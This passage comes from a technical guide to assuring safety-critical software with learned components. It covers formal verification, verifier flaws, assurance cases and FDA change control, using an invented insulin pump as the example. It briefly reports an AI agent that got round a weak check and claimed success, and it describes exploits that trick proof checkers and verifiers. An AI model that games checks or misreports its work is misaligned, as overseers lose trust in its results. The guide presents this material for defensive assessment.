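The invented pump's dose limiter would fail the second check. Its postcondition allows any dose from zero up to the largest safe one, so it doesn't specify an output. A complete requirement would have the limiter return the smaller of the requested dose and 6.0 − 0.9 I, where I is the insulin on board.

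Airbus has replaced some unit tests, which check one function at a time, with proofs on the A400M, A380 and A350. Engineers write preconditions and postconditions for each C function, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it makes maintenance easier. Airbus still relies on integration tests for timing and hardware. In flight control software, Dassault Aviation tried to prove a few hundred conditions that engineers had previously justified by hand. One analysis proved about 85% of them automatically, and a second handled the rest.

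### Whether the property and the assumptions are right

No formal method can find every missing requirement, so the assessor has to look at what the proof leaves out. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps in three verified programs that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and 11 in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each program to the operating system and network.

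One program assumed a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated update could overwrite newer data with an old value. With the same mistake, a pump driver could deliver a dose twice. Two of the tool bugs could make the verifier accept incorrect programs.

The faulty layers typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so testing them thoroughly is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these layers that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

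A recent case has the same pattern. Ten AI agents wrote and verified a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent ran it more than 105 million times on altered inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a crash in a file parser that had no proofs and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger either one.

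Specifications can contain errors too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the mathematical specification of a verified cryptographic library, and one in a proof that the documentation described as complete. The series gives one side of a public dispute. Shortly before it appeared, Cryspen, the library's maker, had written that nobody had found a bug in its verified code.

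### Whether the proof describes the shipped software

A proof about source code applies to the binary only if the compiler preserved the property. DO-178C allows proofs at source level if the developer shows that the results still hold for the compiled code. Airbus analyses the compiler's output, including the effects of its settings. Military Embedded Systems describes a further check for SPARK, a language in which contracts can run as part of the program. Developers run the integration tests once with the contracts on and once with them off, then compare the outputs.

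Rounding creates another problem for neural networks because most verifiers model exact real arithmetic, while processors round each result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Two libraries that add the same network's terms in different orders can therefore produce different outputs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding error to contradict a verifier called MIPVerify. They started with pictures for which MIPVerify had proved that no small change would alter the network's answer. They dimmed each picture until the proof only just succeeded, which left a margin so small that rounding could erase it. Then they tried random changes within the permitted range. They tested 64 pictures on five implementations of the network's arithmetic,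 and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a change that altered the network's answer despite the proof.

Jia and Rinard chose the brightness to make failure likely, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary pictures. The result still shows that the verifier's guarantee was false, and an attacker could search for such inputs in the same way. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An assessor should take this attack seriously if the developer bought the network from someone else.

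There are three main remedies for rounding errors:

- Prove more than the requirement. If the pump's network must propose at least 0.5 units, the developer can prove 0.51. This is enough only if someone has also shown that rounding on the pump's processor changes the output by less than 0.01. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin alone guarantees nothing.
- Round conservatively. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its result covers the rounding in a stated implementation. A faster arithmetic library can invalidate the result.
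- Use whole-number arithmetic, so that the network and the verifier calculate exactly the same values. This seems most practical for a small dosing network, though the developer has to check its accuracy again after the conversion.

The file that moves the network between programs can also cause a mismatch. Developers usually export networks in the ONNX format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) points out that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no exact mathematical definition of what a file computes. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), the definitions of some operations lack critical details, so a verifier and an aircraft computer could interpret the same file differently.

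The Safe ONNX (SONNX) working group, which includes Airbus and Thales, is writing exact definitions of operations. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes the method. Each operation gets a mathematical specification and an implementation specification, with a proof that the implementation specification agrees with the mathematical one. The group can then extract C code and use it as a trusted reference for testing faster versions.

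*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls a profile of this kind promising but notes that its usefulness depends on qualified tools for import, export and code generation. The project it describes used ordinary ONNX, rebuilt the network's algorithm in a modelling tool and copied the parameters with a Python script. An assessor reviewing such a project should ask how the developer checked the script.

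Whatever the format, the developer should run the same inputs through both the model the verifier read and the final binary on the real processor. These should include the inputs where the proof had the smallest margin. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can then confirm that the tested binary is the one that ships.

### Whether the tool can be wrong

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 neural network verification competition gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect. They included reported violations without a valid counterexample in this count. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had the most incorrect answers, with 955.

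Testing verifiers on problems with known answers can expose wrong verdicts. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find, so a verdict of "safe" probably indicates a bug. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built problems that are certain to be safe, and found several numerical tolerance faults and a programming error in popular verifiers.

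General software verification tools also make mistakes on neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that when several tools were tested on 912 problems made from neural network code, 3% of their verdicts were wrong. Most of the tools that made errors raised false alarms, but one, PeSCo, gave wrong "safe" verdicts at a rate of about 17%.

Aviation deals with this risk through tool qualification under the standard DO-330, which has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A code generator for software at design assurance level A needs TQL-1 because its errors go directly into the aircraft's software. A proof tool can only fail to detect an error, so it usually needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the developer relies on it to skip other work at level A or B. At TQL-5, the developer mainly shows that the tool meets its stated requirements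 as used in the project. NASA funded a study that examined soundness problems in three categories of formal tools and simulated the qualification of two real tool sets.

Qualification tests can easily miss rare errors. The competition's winner was penalised for one of more than 3,000 answers. A set of 300 similar tests would miss an error that rare about nine times in ten.

### Certificates that a small program can check

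A stronger remedy is for the verifier to output a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check. Verdicts of "safe" need this certificate, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on the input.

Take the small network from the earlier section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and the claim that y stays below 1.5. The verifier looks for a counterexample and splits the inputs at zero. When x is positive or zero, y equals x, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

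y − x = 0
x ≤ 1
−y ≤ −1.5.

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The certificate for this half is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1), because each line counts once. When x is negative or zero, the lines are y + x = 0, −x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ −1.5, and the same multipliers give the same contradiction. However the verifier found the multipliers, the checker only has to do the additions and confirm that the two halves cover every input.

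Certificates for larger networks have the same form. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes each one as a tree of splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), the multipliers are exact fractions, so the checker makes no rounding errors. But the certificate still describes the ideal network, so the developer has to deal with rounding in the shipped network separately.

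The checker needs scrutiny as well. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the verifier Marabou has a built-in checker that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural network proofs that has itself been proved correct. Exact arithmetic makes such checkers slower. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal.

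Certificates also make results easier to reproduce, because the assessor can check a certificate without repeating a search that may have taken hours. Without one, the assessor has to rerun the search with the same software versions, since a different version can change the verdict. The 2026 competition fixed the version of the program that ran each network, because a counterexample very close to the limit can be valid in one version and invalid in another.

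### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write proofs about software on a scale that was previously impractical. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the human effort behind CompCert, a verified C compiler, at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

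Another project verified xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days and found 11 bugs in it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that this took 6,058 human prompts and 2,153 hours of work by AI agents. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes how agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of program and proof for an OCaml memory manager.

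Nobody can review 180 million lines by hand, and this isn't necessary once a small, reliable checker has accepted the proof. The proof's origin then doesn't matter, and the assessor can concentrate on the checker and on the statement that the proof establishes.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives examples from security software that AI agents wrote and proved, at a cost that had fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. One encoder met its specification but worked for only one set of parameters. A key-derivation function had two parts swapped and still passed every proof check. Known test cases, trials with other programs and human review can catch errors like these. In another case, an agent got round a weak check and reported success, so the assessor should run the checks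 on a machine the agent cannot alter.

Proofs may take the least effort to obtain when an exact specification already exists. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another with about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The original text defined what a correct translation was. People still have to write and review the requirements for a new insulin pump, because there is no original to check it against.

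Checkers have had serious bugs too. Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that checks each proof. In July 2026, the developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting a false theorem. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), an independent checker called nanoda didn't share the flaw. However, nanoda had a different bug, and a single false proof could exploit both. Nanoda's developers have fixed that bug too. The Lean release of September 2026 fixed three more kernel flaws, which AI-driven testing had found.

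A false proof can also get past a correct kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of code that appeared to prove the theorem by exploiting a function for cutting up text whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. The proof relied on an extra axiom, an unproved assumption that the compiler is right, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms included this axiom.

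Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, likewise advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. A tool called comparator automates the main tests. According to Reservoir, comparator rebuilds the project in isolation, confirms that the theorem is the one the reader asked for, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the proof through the kernel. An assessor should run it with an up-to-date second checker.

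### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

A proof, a test report and a clinical study each support a different part of the claim that a product is safe. An assurance case shows how they fit together. In it, the developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, explains why these are sufficient, and gives evidence for each. A good assurance case also records doubts, which engineers call defeaters, and how the developer answered them.

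The main claim for the invented pump could be "The pump never gives an intended wearer an unsafe amount of insulin." The table outlines the supporting claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 units on board is safe for every intended wearer | Clinical data | It may be too much for a child | A doctor sets a lower cap |
| The limiter keeps the software's count at or below the cap | Inductive proof; check of the code | The network may output NaN ("not a number") | The check covered every possible bit pattern |
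| Wearers clear insulin at least as fast as the software assumes | Patient data | Some clear only 8% per step, not 10% | The limiter now assumes 8% |
| The pump delivers each dose once | Driver and hardware tests | The driver may resend a command | The pump ignores a repeated command number |
| The binary behaves like the checked code | Tests on the pump's processor | The compiler settings may differ | The assessor rebuilds the binary and compares hashes |
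| The proof tool's verdict is correct | Qualification tests | The solver may have a bug | An independent checker accepts the certificate |

The argument is that the true amount of insulin from the pump never exceeds the count if the pump delivers no more than the software commands, the wearer clears insulin fast enough and the count rounds up. The proof shows that the count stays within the cap, and the clinical data show that the cap is safe. If any of these claims is false, the main claim has no support.

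Some doubts may remain. Kidney disease can slow insulin clearance, so a wearer who develops it might clear less than 8% per step. The developer could exclude such patients, collect more data or lower the assumed rate again. Until then, the assurance case should list the doubt as unresolved and name the person responsible for it.

### The Nimrod Review and the replies to it

An assurance case can look complete and still miss a fatal danger. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. BAE's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The people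 involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general, saying that many were too long, used obscure language, came from outside consultants who didn't know the equipment well, and served mainly to satisfy a rule. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to look for ways it could be unsafe.

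Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them short and readable, and having people who know the equipment write them. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued in 2015 that every certification method depends on an argument that its evidence is enough. That argument is mostly implicit in a standard such as DO-178C, whereas an assurance case states it openly so that others can challenge it. To counter bias, John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a method that builds confidence only by eliminating specific doubts.

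These replies are persuasive about what a good case can do, but there is little evidence on how often real cases are good. Recording doubts helps less if the developer picks only easy ones, so the assessor should add some. The assessor should also ask what the developer changed as a result of writing the case. For the pump, the developer reduced the largest dose the limiter can sustain from 0.6 to 0.48 units per step because of the doubt about slow clearance. If no doubt has ever changed the design, the assessor has reason to suspect that the case was written only as a formality.

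## Planning changes after release

An assurance case describes one version of a product, but most developers release more than one. They collect more data and retrain the network, sensor makers replace their hardware, and doctors want to treat new groups of patients. Medical devices with learned components generally don't learn while in use. *AEGIS* explains that makers lock them after authorisation and that any later change needs controlled validation. The draft aviation standard ED-324 also excludes models that adapt in service. Each update is therefore a separate release, and the developer can decide long beforehand which changes to allow, how to test them and which evidence to produce again.

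### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the device statute (§ 360e–4 in the U.S. Code) created an exception in December 2022. The FDA may authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The device must already be safe and effective without those changes.

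The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for a device with a learned component. The current version, published under the same title in August 2025, recommends the same three parts for the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it also contains a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the earlier version did.

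The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It states whether people or software will make each change, whether every device will get the same version, and how often updates will come. The FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will produce each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the release to users. The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. Without the comparison to the original, ten updates could each pass while losing one percentage point of sensitivity, for a total loss of ten points.

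The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change individually, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. It also explains how the tests in the protocol control the risks.

Suitable changes include retraining on the same kind of data to improve performance, adding inputs such as another model of camera, and some changes in use, such as tuning the device for a subgroup of its existing patients. The device must keep its intended use. For the invented insulin pump, retraining the network for existing wearers could qualify, but extending the pump to a new group of patients probably could not.

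### An example from the guidance

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors patients in intensive care. A learned model reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies.

The guidance leaves the figures open. Suppose that the original model detects 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and that the maker may lose at most 3 percentage points. A plan could then work as follows:

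1. The description of modifications says that the maker will retrain the model once a year on more recordings of the same signals, and that every hospital will get the same version. False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity must be at least 87%.
2. The modification protocol says which hospitals will supply recordings, how doctors will label the emergencies, and how the maker will keep the test recordings away from the people who train the model. It fixes the statistical tests and says how hospitals will learn about the update.
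3. The impact assessment names the main benefit, which is that nurses are less likely to ignore alarms, and the main risk, which is a missed emergency. It points to the sensitivity test as the control for that risk.
4. After authorisation, the maker collects the data, retrains the model and runs the tests. If the model passes, the maker updates the labelling, informs the hospitals, records the change in its quality system and releases the update. It doesn't need a new submission.

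The FDA also describes an outcome in which the retrained model can predict instability before it begins and the maker wants to advertise this. The maker would then need a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

### When a change departs from the plan

A change listed in the plan can still require a new submission if the maker departs from the plan's protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in the protocol. The maker therefore needs a new submission.

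If a change isn't on the list, the maker applies the FDA's ordinary rules to decide whether it needs a submission. If the new version fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and not release that version, unless an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A maker may always decide not to make a planned change. Editing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

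The FDA says that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". Selling such a device is illegal, and the agency can seek seizure or an injunction.

The statute also limits how much one plan can affect other products. Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. Under section 515C, only the version the FDA reviewed can be the predicate, not versions the maker later produced under the plan. Otherwise, a new product could rely on a comparison with software that the FDA never examined. A changed version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

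### How many makers use these plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but estimates of the share differ. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as reported in Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%.

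*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Together with the 28 from 2024, that makes 50 in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the studies must have identified plans differently. This may be because the FDA's database and a device's public summary sometimes disagree. They did for 9 of the 34 radiology devices, and the radiology researchers had to resolve those cases by hand. Across all medical fields, they counted 170 devices with plans, apparently including devices without AI.

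The public descriptions are often incomplete. According to Eglovitch, 90% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined listed the changes, 83% described a protocol and 72% mentioned an impact assessment. The radiology study gave its plans an average completeness score of five out of eight. None of the public summaries specified what fall in performance would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain more detail, but a hospital that buys the device can't check.

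*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The update was made under a change plan, and the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in any assessed subgroup.

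### The AI Act and UN Regulation 156

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A locked network does not learn in use, so a provider that retrains one has to rely mainly on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition.

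*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. Article 96 leaves practical application to Commission guidelines. A provider that writes the description like an FDA plan, with specific changes, tests and pass marks, gives the assessor something definite to approve. A statement that the provider will improve the model from time to time seems too vague to count as a plan.

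Medical device law has no direct equivalent of substantial modification. For a class III device such as the pump, the notified body must approve any change to the approved design that could affect safety or performance. A retrained network could therefore avoid a new assessment under the AI Act and still need the notified body's approval. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group discusses planned changes in MDCG 2025-6, its guidance on applying the two laws together. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* connects that guidance with rules that a maker should write in advance, including when an update needs revalidation and when the notified body must take part.

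UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers of road vehicles to have a certified software update management system. The certificate is valid for at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects any system an authority has approved and whether it adds or alters functions. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. Inspectors can use an identification number for the approved software to check what a vehicle is running.

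Regulation 156 requires certification of the manufacturer's process for handling updates, while an FDA plan authorises particular changes to a particular device. A car maker with a certified process therefore still has no advance permission to replace its pedestrian detector. But the regulation has firmer rules about installation. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

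### An acceptance test for a retrained model

The intensive-care monitor must detect at least 87% of emergencies. Suppose that the test set contains 400 emergencies and the retrained model detects 368 of them, or 92%. The true rate could be lower, because another 400 emergencies might have given a different result. The maker therefore calculates a one-sided 95% lower bound. With a standard approximation, it is

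0.92 − 1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 0.898.

This is above 0.87, so the model passes.

If 50 of the emergencies involved children and the model detected 46 of those, the observed rate is again 92%. But the bound is now

0.92 − 1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 50) = 0.857,

and the model fails for children. An exact calculation, which is safer for small samples, gives 0.894 and 0.826, so the verdicts stay the same.

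The model could fail this test even if it is no worse for children, because 50 cases are too few. A model that truly detects 92% of cases would pass only about 43% of the time with 50 cases, and would need roughly 300 children for a 90% chance of passing. The maker has to set the sample size before collecting the data. If it added children a few at a time and stopped as soon as the bound rose above 0.87, each look at the data would be another chance to pass by luck. The maker should also decide in advance what happens if only the subgroup fails, for example that children's wards keep the old version.

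Repeated updates create a similar problem. Each test has about a 5% chance of passing a model whose true sensitivity is just below the limit. If ten such models came up for testing over the years, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

A simple remedy is to allow each test only a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which keeps the total chance across ten updates to about 5%. The multiplier then rises from 1.645 to 2.576, and the bound for 368 of 400 falls to 0.885, which still passes. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an AI system judges one study after another while its own procedure keeps changing. The paper's method lets the system defer a decision to a human expert, which would also suit updates with borderline results.

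Using the same test set for every update adds a further problem that this calculation doesn't capture. Developers learn from each result which kinds of model do well on the recordings, even if they never see the recordings themselves. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. Adding new cases for each update and using some cases only once would help.

The same concern applies when a language model grades candidate updates and the developer releases the one with the highest grade. That update may score well because it has learned what the grader favors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such graders, and proposes that developers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update a grader has selected.

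### Which evidence a change invalidates

The developer may have to repeat more than a performance test. The table shows how five changes would affect the evidence for the invented pump. The operational design domain (ODD) includes the people the pump is for.

| Change | Proofs about the network | Proof about the dose limiter | Monitor tests | Performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Void | Still valid | Recheck alarm rates | Void |
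| New glucose sensor | Void if readings have a wider range or larger errors | Still valid | Void | Void |
| Wider ODD | Don't cover the new conditions | Valid only if new wearers clear insulin fast enough | Don't cover the new conditions | Don't cover the new wearers |
| New compiler | Valid for the model; recheck rounding in the binary | Valid for the source code; recheck the binary | Repeat, including timing | Repeat on the new binary |
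| Edited limiter | Still valid | Void | Recheck | Repeat for the whole pump |

Retraining the network voids the proofs about it, but the limiter's proof remains valid because it applies to any network. Suppose the new network mistakenly outputs hundredths of a unit, so a dose of 0.5 units is read as 50. The limiter would still keep insulin on board at or below 6.0 units. But the pump would give the largest permitted dose at almost every step, so the wearer could get far more insulin than they need. The cap limits the harm a bad update can do, but the developer still needs the other tests to detect one.

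Problems caused by a wider ODD are harder to notice because the proof still checks without errors. If the maker extended the pump to people with kidney disease who clear only 6% of their active insulin in each step, instead of the assumed 8%, the limiter's steady dose of 0.48 units could raise their insulin on board towards 0.48 / 0.06 = 8.0 units, a third above the cap. The maker therefore also needs to review the hazard analysis and the specification when widening the ODD.

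Editing the limiter doesn't affect what the network proposes, but it can break the requirement for useful doses. If an engineer lowered the limiter's maximum from 1.0 to 0.4 units per step, the proof about the network would remain valid, but the pump could never deliver the required 0.5 units.

Developers can build a table like this from the assurance case. For each planned change, they mark the assumptions that might no longer hold and trace which claims depend on them.

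### Reusing earlier proof work

After retraining a network, the developer has to prove its properties again, but incremental verification can reuse parts of the old proof that might still work.

Take the small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1 and the claim that y is at most 1.5. Interval bounds proved the claim only after a split at x = 0. Suppose that retraining changes the network to

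y = 1.1 ReLU(x) + 1.05 ReLU(−x).

A tool that starts from scratch would first get an upper bound of 2.15 and then have to search for a useful split. An incremental tool starts with the old split, calculates bounds of 1.1 and 1.05 for the two halves, and finishes. The new proof is as sound as one from scratch because the tool reuses only the split and recalculates every bound.

Real proofs can involve thousands of splits, so finding good splits takes much of the time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool that removes the splits that contributed little from the old tree and uses the rest to guide the new search. It was 2.4 times as fast on average as running the verifier from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

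An earlier method, presented in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (2022), reuses regions of values instead of splits. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic recorded regions in the middle of the network from which the remaining layers always give the right answer. For a modified network, their tool first checks that these regions still lead to the right answer. If the permitted inputs then land inside one of them, the tool can skip the remaining layers. This made verification up to 4.1 times as fast.

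A 3.8-fold speedup cuts a ten-hour proof to about two hours and 40 minutes, which helps a team that retrains every week. It won't make a proof practical if it was far from practical before. Both studies also focused on small changes, such as storing the parameters with fewer bits. Retraining on much new data can change a network more, and the old splits may then be less useful.

For conventional code, contracts are the main way to limit rechecking after a change. If a programmer edits a function without changing its preconditions or postconditions, the tool has to recheck only that function, because proofs about its callers rely on the contract, not on the function's body. If the contract changes, the tool must recheck the callers too.

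### Version control, staged release and rollback

Evidence applies only to the exact combination of parts it was produced for. The record of each pump release should therefore identify, by version number or hash, the network's parameters, the source code, the compiler and its settings, the sensor model, the specification, the test data and the proof certificates. The pump should also log the version with every dose, so that investigators can tell which network proposed it. The FDA treats the change plan as a versioned item too, with its own title and number, which the authorisation letter cites.

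In a staged release, the maker gives the update to a few users first. Suppose 100,000 people wear the pump and a faulty update would seriously harm one in 100 of those who receive it within two weeks. In that time, it would harm about 1,000 people if everyone received it at once, but about two if only 200 people received it first.

The first stage might also miss the fault. The chance that all 200 wearers would be unharmed is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Even if none were harmed, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates of harm above 1.5%. If the next stage covered 2,000 people, the fault would almost certainly appear, but it would harm about 20 of them. Staged release therefore limits the damage from a bad update but provides weak evidence that an update is good, so the maker can't use it in place of the acceptance test. The stages should also include the groups with the least test data, since a stage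 with 200 healthy adults would provide no evidence about children.

Before a release, the maker has to write the rules for stopping it, including who may decide and how quickly. Rollback, or returning to the previous version, needs its own tests because the old software has to work with settings and records that the new software may have changed. The next section covers the field data that should trigger a decision to stop a release.

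The pump's most important record is its count of insulin on board. The limiter's proof assumes I(0) = 0, which is true when someone first puts on the pump. If an update or rollback restarts the software and resets the count to zero while the wearer has 6.0 units on board, the proof no longer applies. If the network then requests as much insulin as possible, the wearer could have about 9.1 units on board 40 minutes later, while the software's count shows 6.0. The pump should carry the count over, or assume 6.0 units after any restart until enough time has passed.

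Rolling back does not help if the old version has a worse fault than the new one, for instance a security hole that the update closed. For that case, the maker should have a third option, such as the fallback controller.

### Updates to a supplier's model

A maker can plan changes this way only if it controls when the model changes. If a device uses a general-purpose language model that runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier can update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI, so there is no established practice to copy.

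The FDA raised the problem in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency makes clear that the device maker must evaluate the finished device even if another company built the underlying model, and asks how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* explains that a changed device might have to repeat the benchmark tests it passed before release, and that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one way to arrange this. The FDA (2026) took comments until 19 October, and the professional society RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it received more than 500.

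A maker can already reduce the risk through its contract with the supplier, who can agree to keep a fixed version available for a stated period and to give notice before withdrawing it. Article 25 of the AI Act supports this approach by requiring a written agreement in which suppliers of components for high-risk systems promise the provider the information and technical access it needs. A maker that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids surprise updates but has to maintain the model itself.

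The maker should also check that the supplier keeps its promise. It could send the model the same 200 test cases every day and compare the answers. If an unannounced update alters the answers to 2% of cases, the chance of noticing on the first day is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. If the update alters one answer in 10,000, the chance is only 2%. Some language models give different answers from one run to the next even without an update, so the maker first has to measure that variation.

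When the check finds a change, the device should switch from the model to its fallback until the new version passes the acceptance test. The check can miss a small, rare change, so the device still needs the dose limiter.

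## Monitoring performance in use

An acceptance test measures a new release on data the maker collected beforehand. After release, the patients, the sensors and the users' habits can change while the software stays the same. Post-market monitoring is the planned collection and analysis of data on a product's performance after release. A runtime monitor checks a single dose or steering command within seconds, whereas post-market monitoring is used to find patterns across many users over weeks or months.

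A monitoring plan must state what the maker will measure, how it will learn the correct answers and after what delay, which results trigger an alarm, who responds, and when they must stop the system.

### What can change after release

The inputs can change, for example if a supplier alters its glucose sensor so that it reads 10 mg/dl too high. The maker of the hypothetical pump can detect this by comparing this month's readings with those in the acceptance test, which doesn't require knowing any true outcomes. With 100,000 wearers and 288 readings a day from each, the maker receives 28.8 million readings a day. A significance test on so many readings would flag differences too small to matter, so the alarm should depend on the size of the shift.

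The relation between input and outcome can also change, which engineers call concept drift. If wearers switch to a faster-acting insulin, their readings may look much the same, but a given reading will call for a different dose. Confirming such a change requires comparing predictions with outcomes. The pump's maker can do this soon, because the outcome is the wearer's glucose over the next few hours. For a program that looks for early cancer, the outcome may not be known for years.

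People can change how they use the system. Wearers may start silencing alarms, or a hospital may use an intensive-care monitor on an ordinary ward. The maker can detect both changes from logs, but needs outcome data to find out whether they cause harm.

### Where the true answer comes from

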